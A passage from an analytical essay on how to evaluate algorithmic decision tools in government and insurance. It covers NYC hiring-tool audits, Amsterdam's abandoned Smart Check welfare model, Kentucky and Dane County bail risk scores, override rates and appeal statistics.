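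Auditors may also use invented "test data" if there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. They did so in 16% of the reports, and in another 9% the researchers couldn't tell whether the data was real or invented. Some test data came from a random number generator, so applicants can't learn anything about the tool from those audits.

Even with real applicants, auditors often didn't know who they were. In 83% of audits, some people's race or sex was missing. The effect can be large. Return to the 100 men and 100 women, and suppose that another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 40 of 150 women, or 27%, and the impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.53. If all 50 were women and all advanced, the rate is 90 of 150, or 60%, and the ratio rises to 1.2 when measured against the men's rate. More generally,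 if *s* members of a group advanced out of *n*, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds wherever an audit disclosed the number of missing people. In 70% of cases, the ratio could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes that all the missing people belonged to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely and deliberately extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants were split between groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Many audits could therefore have missed disparities, though the calculations do not show that they did.

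Companies treated the audits as certificates despite this uncertainty. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the version containing this claim omitted the number of applicants in each group. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, but one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything. The existence of an audit had become the evidence of fairness, which is close to what Edelman found in workplaces.

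### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, after an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. DCWP's reviewers hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

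DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two about hiring tools during the audit period. That count is little evidence of how employers behaved. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about such tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached DCWP. An applicant who gets no notice is also unlikely to know that software rejected her. *Null Compliance* partly blames the law, which it says gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller blamed the department for not being proactive enough.

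The city's reviews were poor. They found only 1 case, while the Comptroller's staff found 17. Those 17 were potential breaches of the duties to audit, publish and notify, so the gap does not measure discrimination. A reviewer could find all 17 and still not know how many people had lost a job because of the software.

DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. Sam Levine became the department's commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early enforcement actions over matters such as delivery workers' pay and illegal fees at employment agencies, but none under Local Law 144. By November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York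 City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among the department's main areas of scrutiny and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. A bill in the City Council would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement.

The promised demonstrations could reduce employers' freedom to decide that the law doesn't cover them, because an inspector who watches recruiters at work can see how much weight they give a score. The demonstrations wouldn't change what the impact ratio measures.

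### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A weak law and employers with little interest in obeying it could explain New York's failures. Amsterdam's case is harder to explain, because the city tried seriously to build a fair system and let outsiders examine it. Officials began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen applications for welfare benefits. When a caseworker thought an application looked suspicious, investigators could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. They found no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It also wanted to avoid repeating the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the state wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

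Amsterdam trained its welfare model, Smart Check, on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, including assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that shows how each fact contributes to the score. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by journalists from three outlets that the Pulitzer Center republished, reports that the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

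The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others that advises the city on behalf of people who claim welfare, objected to the experiment. City staff presented the plan to it in autumn 2021, and its criticism led them to use fewer variables and to drop age. After six months the council stopped taking part. In March 2022 it wrote that the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued", but the city went ahead.

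Proportionality is a legal question as well as a political one. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, sets out the test for indirect discrimination. A neutral-looking practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and uses means that are suitable and necessary. The means are necessary only if they are proportionate to the intrusion and no milder alternative exists. A bias test can help show a disadvantage, but it can't show that the city needed to score every applicant. Weerts notes that the risk of discrimination also depends on what happens to the people selected and whether they have an accessible way to object that corrects mistakes in time.

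### The bias tests and the reweighting

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model that show how much depends on the definition of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
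|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on most of these measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The results differ by measure because the groups' recorded error rates differ. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were worth investigating, against 47% of the Dutch. When such rates differ, a model that makes mistakes generally can't perform equally for both groups on every measure. The recorded rates may be biased, since they came from officials' judgements.

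Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that standard, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman. The city ran the same test on its own caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

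To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had been worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among the rest, it did the reverse. This weakened the statistical link between nationality and a high score. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the two groups now differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong. The model also put full-time parents at a greater disadvantage than before, and the city hadn't tested for bias against them.

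### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the retrained model in a pilot in mid-2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and the chance that a flagged application deserved investigation barely changed. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold set too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. Raising the threshold could have fixed this, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

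Part of the gap may be due to chance. If half of the applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a difference that random variation could easily produce. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not be certain that the model wasn't discriminating. The comparison with caseworkers is also imperfect. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the model's evaluations with theirs.

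In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. By the city's rough estimate it had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

### Competing lessons

The process arguably worked. The city said in advance that the model had to be fair and better than its caseworkers, tested it on a limited number of people, found that it was neither, and stopped before the damage spread. Many public bodies have done much worse. De Koning thought the city had stopped too soon and wanted another 12 months to improve the model.

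This reading is right about the pilot, but it overrates the earlier privacy reviews, consultants and laboratory bias test, which had all cleared the model. In *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview with the university news site Cursor, Weerts says that discrimination can really be determined only after it has happened. If so, the live trial is the most important check, and it necessarily exposes real people to the risk of discrimination.

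Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought it had used every tool of responsible AI on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". De Zwart thought the city should instead look for people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it. The Participation Council raised a similar objection, which a better pilot would not have resolved.

Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, worried that the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling people is justified. Council members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. By then the city had been working on it for years, and in IJmker's view the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

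Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected to the decision to end the pilot. The city had gone back to caseworkers whose screening its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias but postponed it several times. This is another instance of the baseline problem, since ending the pilot removed one source of harm but left an older one in place. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always told the city so.

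### What compliance records make possible

Outsiders could have this argument in detail because Amsterdam had kept its records and was willing to share them. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' data, so the journalists sent tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes. That is how they found the disadvantage for parents. The method depended on trusting the city, which couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results. But the alternative was usually no evidence. Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias.

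In New York, too, the Comptroller's staff could check DCWP's reviews, and Gerchick and colleagues could find the random test data, because the law had forced employers to publish something. The researchers recommend changes that would make such checks easier: a central public collection, old audits kept alongside new ones, a version number for each tool, and the date the employer first used it. With dated versions, a researcher could at least tell whether a change in the ratios followed a change in the software.

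Records can also preserve a claim after later evidence contradicts it. The Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's online list of public-sector algorithms, still has an entry for Smart Check titled *Researchworthiness*, which the city last changed in September 2025. The entry lists the system as out of use but still includes the city's pre-pilot findings that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics" and identifies applications worth investigating better than staff do. It doesn't include the pilot's results.

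## Comparing officials' decisions before and after automation

Amsterdam stopped its pilot within months, so nobody could learn how years of using the model would have changed the city's conduct. When a system stays in use, researchers can count, for example, how many payments officials suspend, defendants they release or families they investigate while using it. If the organisation kept the same counts before it adopted the software, researchers can estimate how much of the change is due to the software.

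### A difference between two differences

The most important choice is which decision to compare. In the imaginary benefits office, researchers should count suspended payments rather than flags, because a flag led to a check of the claim in year one and to a loss of income in year two. The office must define a suspension the same way throughout and start counting well before it adopts the tool. It also needs a comparison group, such as offices with similar claimants and no tool. After estimating the difference, researchers should keep measuring it, since officials may return to old habits or come to rely on the tool more.

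Suppose the office suspended 4% of claims in the year before it bought the tool, and 10% once it stopped payment on every flag. Over the same period, similar offices went from 4% to 5%. Comparing the office only with its own past gives an effect of six percentage points. The method called difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group (B) from the change in the adopting office (A):

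effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before) = (10 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 5 percentage points

On 10,000 claims, that is about 500 extra suspensions a year from the tool and the new payment rule combined. Year one helps to separate the two effects, because the office had the tool then but suspended only the 400 claims that staff had confirmed as wrong, so the rate stayed at 4%. Suspensions therefore rose when the office changed its rule. Without the year-one figure, an evaluator would probably have blamed the software.

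The method depends on the parallel-trends assumption: without the change, the office's suspension rate would have moved by as many points as the rate in the comparison offices. Let *Y*(0) be 1 if a claim would have been suspended without the change and 0 if not. The assumption is then

E[*Y*(0) after | A] − E[*Y*(0) before | A] = E[*Y*(0) after | B] − E[*Y*(0) before | B]

Nobody can verify this, because the first term describes something that never happened. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, which makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it. An office that buys a fraud tool because fraud is rising would probably have suspended more claims anyway. If its suspension rate would have reached 7% without the tool, the true effect is three points, not five.

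The comparison is also harder when the groups start at different levels. If the comparison offices had gone from 8% to 10%, their rate would have risen by two points, or by a quarter. The imaginary office, which started at 4%, would have reached 6% without the tool if we assume the same rise in points, or 5% if we assume the same proportional rise. The mix of claimants can change too. If the tool's reputation deters eligible people from applying, they won't appear in the figures, so the office should also track who applies.

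### Kentucky's bail recommendations

In Kentucky, a court officer usually telephones a judge within 24 hours of an arrest, and the judge decides in a few minutes whether the defendant must pay money to leave jail. In 2011 the officer used a checklist to calculate a risk score from 0 to 24, and could tell the judge whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. Under a state law that took effect on 8 June that year, release without money bail became the recommended decision for everyone scoring below 14, meaning everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

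In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied the law using more than a million criminal cases. She used an interrupted time series, which looks for a break from the earlier trend on the date of a reform. Judges considerably changed the bail they set, but the share of defendants released rose only a little. The changes faded as judges went back to their old habits, while missed court dates and crime by released defendants increased. A study that counted only bail decisions, or stopped after a few months, would have greatly overstated the law's effect.

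An interrupted time series can't separate the reform's effect from that of anything else that changed in June 2011. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses high-risk defendants in the same state as a comparison group. The law gave judges no recommendation for these defendants, so their cases show how bail was changing in general. The study covers around 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges set no money bail in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. The recommendation raised this share by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, an increase of about half.

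The two groups did not diverge before June 2011, but this check covers only three months because the state had changed its scoring method that March. Albright also compared defendants just either side of the cut-off. After the law, those who scored just below 14 were 13.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above the cut-off. The gap was already 6.1 percentage points before the law, because judges heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and those just above the cut-off more often had a felony conviction. Subtracting this earlier gap leaves 7.6 percentage points for the recommendation itself, compared with a 16% rate of avoiding money bail among defendants who scored 14.

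Albright corrects for a flaw in this calculation. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, and some may have ignored it before, so part of the 7.6 points could come from judges considering it for the first time. Albright checks this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. There, the risk level made a difference of 6.7 points before the law and 8.3 points after. If the level affects all judges alike, about 81% of decisions (6.7 ÷ 8.3) already took it into account before the law. Correcting for the rest reduces the effect of the recommendation to 6.2 points.

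The scores themselves had not changed, so better prediction cannot easily explain why judges became more lenient. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shifts some of the blame from the judge to the legislature if a released defendant commits a violent crime. The figures are consistent with this explanation, but they are not direct evidence of what judges feared.

The recommendation also widened a racial gap. It raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 17.5 percentage points for White defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, who had been treated similarly before the law. Most of this gap came from differences between judges. A judge's response to the recommendation was about four points smaller for every ten-point increase in the Black share of their cases. A uniform recommendation can therefore produce unequal results across a state even if each judge treats Black and White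 defendants alike. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different trends across courts, and Albright regards the two results as consistent.

In July 2013 Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the score built on cases from 300 jurisdictions. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) reported that crime among released defendants had fallen by close to 15% while more people were being released. Stevenson later concluded that the claim was mistaken. Judges in all 120 counties began using the score on the same day, which left no county for comparison. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2018) write that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them."

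### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

A randomised trial does not need the parallel-trends assumption, because cases are assigned the tool at random. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first such trial of a risk score in a criminal court. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases, staff gave the judge a printout with the PSA's scores for missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime, along with a bail recommendation. Judges decided odd-numbered cases without the printout. The county assigned cases this way from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

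The first 1,891 cases showed almost no overall effect. When judges had the printout, they released 705 of 948 defendants (74.4%) on a signature bond, a promise to return that requires no payment. Without the printout, they released 705 of 943 (74.8%) on a signature bond.

An unchanged average can hide changes in opposite directions, and the full data showed such changes. According to the summary of the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), when the court saw the printout, defendants with high scores had to pay bail more often and those with low scores had to pay it less often. Among people scoring five out of six for new crime, signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%, while bail of $500 or less rose from 19% to 30%. The trial found no significant change in new crime, missed court dates, days in jail before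 the case ended or racial disparities. New crime occurred in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without.

Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The scores did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, and bail seemed to deter few people. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low bail. If so, even a much better score could not have reduced crime by much.

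The trial's conclusion that the tool did no harm depends on what counts as harm. More high-scoring defendants had to find money for bail, with no measurable reduction in crime or missed hearings. Other defendants were spared that cost. A reader who looked only at crime and jail days would miss this shift in who had to find bail money.

To test whether the printout led to better decisions, researchers had to deal with the same missing outcomes as in the bail simulations. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way round the problem. Let *q* be the share of defendants who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Some of them get a signature bond, and the rest get bail they didn't need:

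needless bail = *q* − share who got a signature bond and committed no new crime

Nobody knows *q*, but random assignment makes it the same on average in both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one group from the other. In the interim data, 503 of the 948 defendants in the printout group (53.1%) got a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 494 of 943 in the other group (52.4%). The printout therefore reduced needless bail by an estimated 0.7 percentage points. The share who got a signature bond and then committed a crime was also lower with the printout (21.3%, compared with 22.4%). Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in judges' decisions. If the score alone had decided, the decisions would have been worse, mainly because it would have imposed more needless bail. The large language model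 they tested would also have done worse, though models have improved a lot since.

The county expanded its use of the assessment before these results were available. In a memo headed *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The two-year follow-up had barely begun for the last cases. The expansion ended the comparison, because no new defendants would go before a judge without the printout.

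*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a second trial of the same score, in four Utah counties. In its 9,855 cases, judges decided on bail from paper files, without a hearing. Dane County's judges had mostly been more lenient than the score, but Utah's were much harsher. In 52.7% of cases decided without the score, they set cash bail when the score would have recommended against it. With the score, they did so in 46.1% of cases. The recommendations seem to have made judges more lenient, but the judges still rejected them in about half of all cases.

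### What an override rate means

To show that people remain in charge, agencies often start with the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject. The best-known example of a very low rate comes from Poland's profiling of unemployed people. From 2014, job centres gave registered jobseekers a computerised interview of 24 questions, and software sorted the jobseekers into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Counsellors could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, found that they did so in 0.58% of cases.

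Counsellors may have seldom intervened because they deferred to the computer, because the profiles were usually right, or because disagreeing could get them into trouble. The Polish report mentions lack of time, fear of superiors and a belief that the computer was objective, so deference and fear may both have contributed. The low rate of intervention is consistent with all of these explanations, but other data can distinguish between them.

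| Possible reason for a low override rate | Extra data needed | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is good | Review of a random sample by experts who cannot see the recommendation | The experts usually reach the same decision |
| Officials defer to the tool | Cases in which the recommendation is withheld at random, or is known to be wrong | Officials disagree much more often when they can't see it, and follow it even when it is wrong |
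| Disagreeing is costly | Time, paperwork and approvals needed for an override, and any disciplinary record | Overrides rise when the agency removes a step |

Dane County's trial provides the second kind of data. According to counts in a preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), judges decided against the tool's recommendation in 284 of 943 cases (30.1%) when they had not seen it, and in 232 of 948 (24.5%) when they had. So the judges would have agreed with the tool about 70% of the time anyway, and seeing its advice raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. An agency that reported only the 24.5% override rate, or the 75.5% agreement rate, would not show how little the tool had influenced the judges. In Poland, a similar test could have shown how often counsellors would have chosen a different profile on their own.

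The direction of overrides also matters. When Dane County's judges disagreed with a recommendation they hadn't seen, they were more lenient than the tool in 195 cases and harsher in 89. In Utah, judges were harsher than the tool in nearly all disagreements. A rule that made overrides more difficult would therefore have increased cash bail in Dane County and reduced it in Utah.

Evaluators can also examine whether officials reject the right recommendations. For example, two agencies might each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. Staff at the first reject 10 wrong recommendations and 90 sound ones, while staff at the second reject 60 wrong and 40 sound. Both agencies report an override rate of 10%, but only the second catches most of the tool's errors.

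Since 2016, the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of suspected abuse or neglect to help staff decide which to investigate. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score, which made it possible to study how staff responded to errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score on their screen was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions also changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

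That is encouraging evidence for human oversight, but it comes from people who had other information, such as what the caller said. It also covers only errors caused by software faults, which may produce scores that look odd beside the case file. A score based on years of biased records may match the file perfectly.

Outcomes after an override are harder to interpret. In Utah, among cases where the score favoured release without bail but judges hadn't seen it, 14.0% of defendants given cash bail were rearrested, compared with 9.8% of those released without bail. The judges may have spotted risks that the score missed, or bail itself may have changed what defendants did, by keeping some in jail or causing others to lose their jobs. Imai and colleagues warn that such raw rates cannot show which decisions were right.

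Officials can also change a tool's result without overriding it. A Polish counsellor who wanted a different profile could in principle have helped a jobseeker choose different answers, and the log would have recorded agreement with the tool. An evaluator should therefore look for signs of altered inputs, such as answers edited shortly before a score is final or many cases clustered just to one side of a threshold.

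### From caseworkers to system designers

Even an official who freely overrides an automated system may be deciding less than before. Political scientists have long argued that front-line staff make much of policy in practice, because they decide how strictly to apply a rule in each case. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, traces this idea to Michael Lipsky's 1980 work and presents it alongside a later argument by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis that computerisation moves discretion to the people who design the system. Once a rule is in code, a caseworker can no longer relax it for one family unless somebody changes the system.

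Kentucky's cut-off shows how much a designer can decide. About 90% of defendants scored below the cut-off of 14, so the law recommended no money bail for them, whereas judges had been granting release without money bail to about a third of defendants. A cut-off that matched judges' existing practice would have been below 4. Elected legislators chose the higher cut-off in a public law. Elsewhere, a vendor or an analyst may set the cut-off, and the reason may go unrecorded.

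Researchers can measure part of this shift by comparing officials with one another. If individual officials suspended between 2% and 12% of similar claims before automation, and between 9% and 11% after it, their own judgement now has less influence. That could be an improvement, since a claimant's income would depend less on who handled the file, but it could also mean that officials no longer make exceptions. To find out, researchers can check whether staff still correct errors in unusual cases, such as that of the amputee whose assessor recorded no foot problems. A list of every threshold and who can change it would show who now has the discretion.

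Dedyaev argues that moving discretion into code makes harsh systems hard to undo. His main example is MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud, which falsely accused tens of thousands of people. Michigan switched it on with one administrative decision, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Dedyaev compares six American systems and finds that drift towards control is routine, because agencies can count money saved and violations found much more easily than harm prevented. Six cases, some of them well-known scandals, cannot show how common such drift is. HMRC's retreat from immediate suspensions also shows that an agency can sometimes reverse itself without a court order.

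Governments often respond to worries about lost discretion by requiring a person to review an algorithm's output. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some ban fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to disagree with the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They struggle to judge how reliable a recommendation is, and their presence can make a faulty tool seem acceptable while shifting blame onto front-line staff. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and give evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve it.

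The Allegheny findings count against a blanket version of Green's criticism, because staff there caught some errors, but they support his remedy. People's ability to correct a tool seems to depend on the tool, the information they have and the burden of disagreeing, so an agency has to test whether its own officials can do it. Dane County ran such a test and found that its judges often disagreed with the tool, but that the tool did not improve their decisions.

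### Where the comparison breaks down

Every estimate in this section assumes that the cases or offices it compares do not affect each other. A judge in Dane County saw the printout in about half of all cases. After a few months, that judge might have learned which facts raise a score and begun to weigh them the same way in cases without a printout. The two groups of cases would then look alike even though the tool had changed decisions in both. Ben-Michael and colleagues must assume this did not happen. They analyzed only first arrests to make the assumption more credible, but a judge could still learn from other defendants' cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reassigned the Dane County cases to simulated judges to study how judges' biases alter the estimated effect.

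Assigning the tool to whole courts or offices instead of single cases reduces such spillovers but leaves far fewer units to compare. The imaginary office handles 10,000 claims, so random variation between claims shifts its suspension rate by only about 0.3 points. That figure understates the uncertainty, because a new manager or a local factory closure can affect thousands of claims at once. A common check is to treat each comparison office in turn as if it had adopted the tool and count how many show a change as large as the real adopter's. With one adopter and four other offices, the adopter will show the largest change one time in five by chance. Reducing that to 5% takes 20 offices, and few countries have 20 comparable welfare agencies or supreme courts.

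Officials also tend to introduce several reforms at once. After Lucas County, Ohio, adopted the PSA, Arnold Ventures, the successor to the foundation that had praised Kentucky's results, reported that the share of defendants released without having to post bail had nearly doubled. Its article now carries a notice that the research behind its conclusions could not be reproduced, and that a new analysis had used a larger and more recent sample. Even if the doubling were reliable, it would not show how much of the change was due to the score. Butcher, Cissner and Jensen (2026) describe how Lucas County and New Orleans introduced the score alongside diversion programmes, which steer people away from prosecution or jail, and other measures to reduce jail populations. Introducing the measures in different months or different courts would have made it possible to separate their effects.

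Difference-in-differences is least reliable when the surrounding regime changes, because it removes any change the two groups share. In the invented example, suspensions in the comparison offices rose from 4% to 5%, and the formula counts that one-point rise as something that would have happened anyway. Suppose the ministry saw how much money the first office was saving and told every office to suspend payments more readily. The one-point rise is then also an effect of the tool, so the true effect on the first office is six points, and thousands of claimants elsewhere have lost payments because of a tool their own offices don't use. The formula still gives five points for the first office and zero for the others. To find the mistake, an evaluator would need the ministry's instruction, its date and the reasons officials gave for it.

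## What appeals, reversals and waiting times reveal

Internal instructions are often hard to obtain, but people who challenge a decision leave records that outsiders can count. Unlike counts of suspensions or refusals, these records measure people's ability to contest what an organisation does to them, which is one part of the power relation between them. Appeal records are easy to misread, however, because people who appeal are rarely typical of everyone the organisation refused.

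### Four measures

The appeal rate is the number of appeals divided by the number of decisions people could have appealed. The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer changes. Time to decision runs from a person's request to an answer they can act on. The burden of appealing includes fees, hours of paperwork, lost income and, in medicine, pain during the wait.

| Change | How it could reflect a shift of power to the organisation | Another explanation |
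|---|---|---|
| Appeal rate falls | Letters omit reasons or deadlines, so people give up | The organisation makes fewer mistakes |
| Reversal rate rises | The organisation refuses first and looks properly only when someone objects | Appellants send better evidence |
| Decisions take longer | People go without money or treatment while the organisation waits | Staff examine difficult cases more carefully |
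| Appealing costs more | Only people with time, money or help can contest a decision | Cases have become more complicated |

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose the imaginary benefits office makes its rule stricter again. It still stops payment on all 1,000 flagged claims, 600 of which are sound, but it now resumes payment only if the claimant wins an appeal. One hundred people appeal and 80 win, so the appeal rate is 10% and the reversal rate is 80%.

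A critic might conclude that 80% of the stops were wrong, and a manager that only 80 of the 1,000 were. Neither conclusion follows. Let *n* be the number of stops, *a* the number of appeals and *w* the number of wins. If every appeal ruling is correct, the office wrongly stopped at least *w* payments. At most, it also wrongly stopped every payment that nobody appealed:

*w* ≤ wrongful stops ≤ *w* + (*n* − *a*)

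Here the limits are 80 and 980, and the true figure is 600. The reversal rate overstates the problem because people with sound claims were more likely to appeal (80 of 600, or 13%) than the others (20 of 400, or 5%). In another office, the reversal rate could understate the problem if the people with the best cases were too ill to appeal.

The reversal rate can also change when the number of errors stays the same. If the office introduces a ten-page appeal form, perhaps only 20 people appeal and 19 of them win. The rate rises to 95%, although the office has made the same 600 mistakes and corrected fewer of them. If the office writes clearer letters, perhaps 300 people appeal and 240 win. The rate is still 80%, but three times as many people get their money back as before.

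These limits depend on what counts as a correct ruling. An inspector general's report on American health insurers gives the example of an insurer that refuses to pay because the file contains no referral, then pays when the patient supplies one on appeal. The first decision was reasonable given the file, but the patient was entitled to the money all along. Counting unreasonable decisions is therefore a way to judge the officials, while measuring the burden on the public requires counting everyone who had to appeal to get what they were owed.

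### Checking the cases nobody appealed

The office can narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of the 900 stops that nobody appealed. Suppose staff who had no part in the original decisions review 100 of them and find that 58 were wrong. The estimated total is

80 + 0.58 × 900 = 602

The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is about 1.96 × 900 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100) = 87. The office can therefore narrow its estimate of wrongful stops from between 80 and 980 to between about 515 and 689. This assumes that the reviewers judge correctly and can get the evidence they need, which may be difficult if claimants have moved or given up.

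The office can also use that estimate to calculate the share of its wrongful stops that appeals correct. With the original letters, the share is 80 of about 600, or 13%. With the clearer letters, it would be 240 of 600, or 40%, so this measure shows an improvement that doesn't appear in the reversal rate.

An agency can keep losing appeals, and correct each case, without changing the rule that led to them, as Australia's government did when tribunals ruled against its Robodebt welfare debts. Evaluators should therefore also count how often an organisation loses appeals on the same grounds as before.

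### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. The government pays for each service in traditional Medicare, but in Medicare Advantage it pays private insurers a fixed monthly amount for each member, adjusted for health risks. These insurers must cover the same services, but they can profit by refusing care. They can require approval before treatment, known as prior authorisation, and can also refuse to pay afterwards.

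The best-known reversal rate comes from *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). From 2014 to 2016, insurers wholly or partly overturned 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed to them, or about 649,000 out of 863,000. Those appeals covered only about 1% of the 101 million denials in those years. Even if every ruling was correct, the share of all denials that were wrongful could have been anywhere from under 1% to over 99%.

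In 82% of those reversals, the insurer had refused to pay a provider for treatment the patient had already received. A June 2026 letter from Democrats in Congress, on the website of the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), nevertheless presents the 75% as a figure for prior authorisation.

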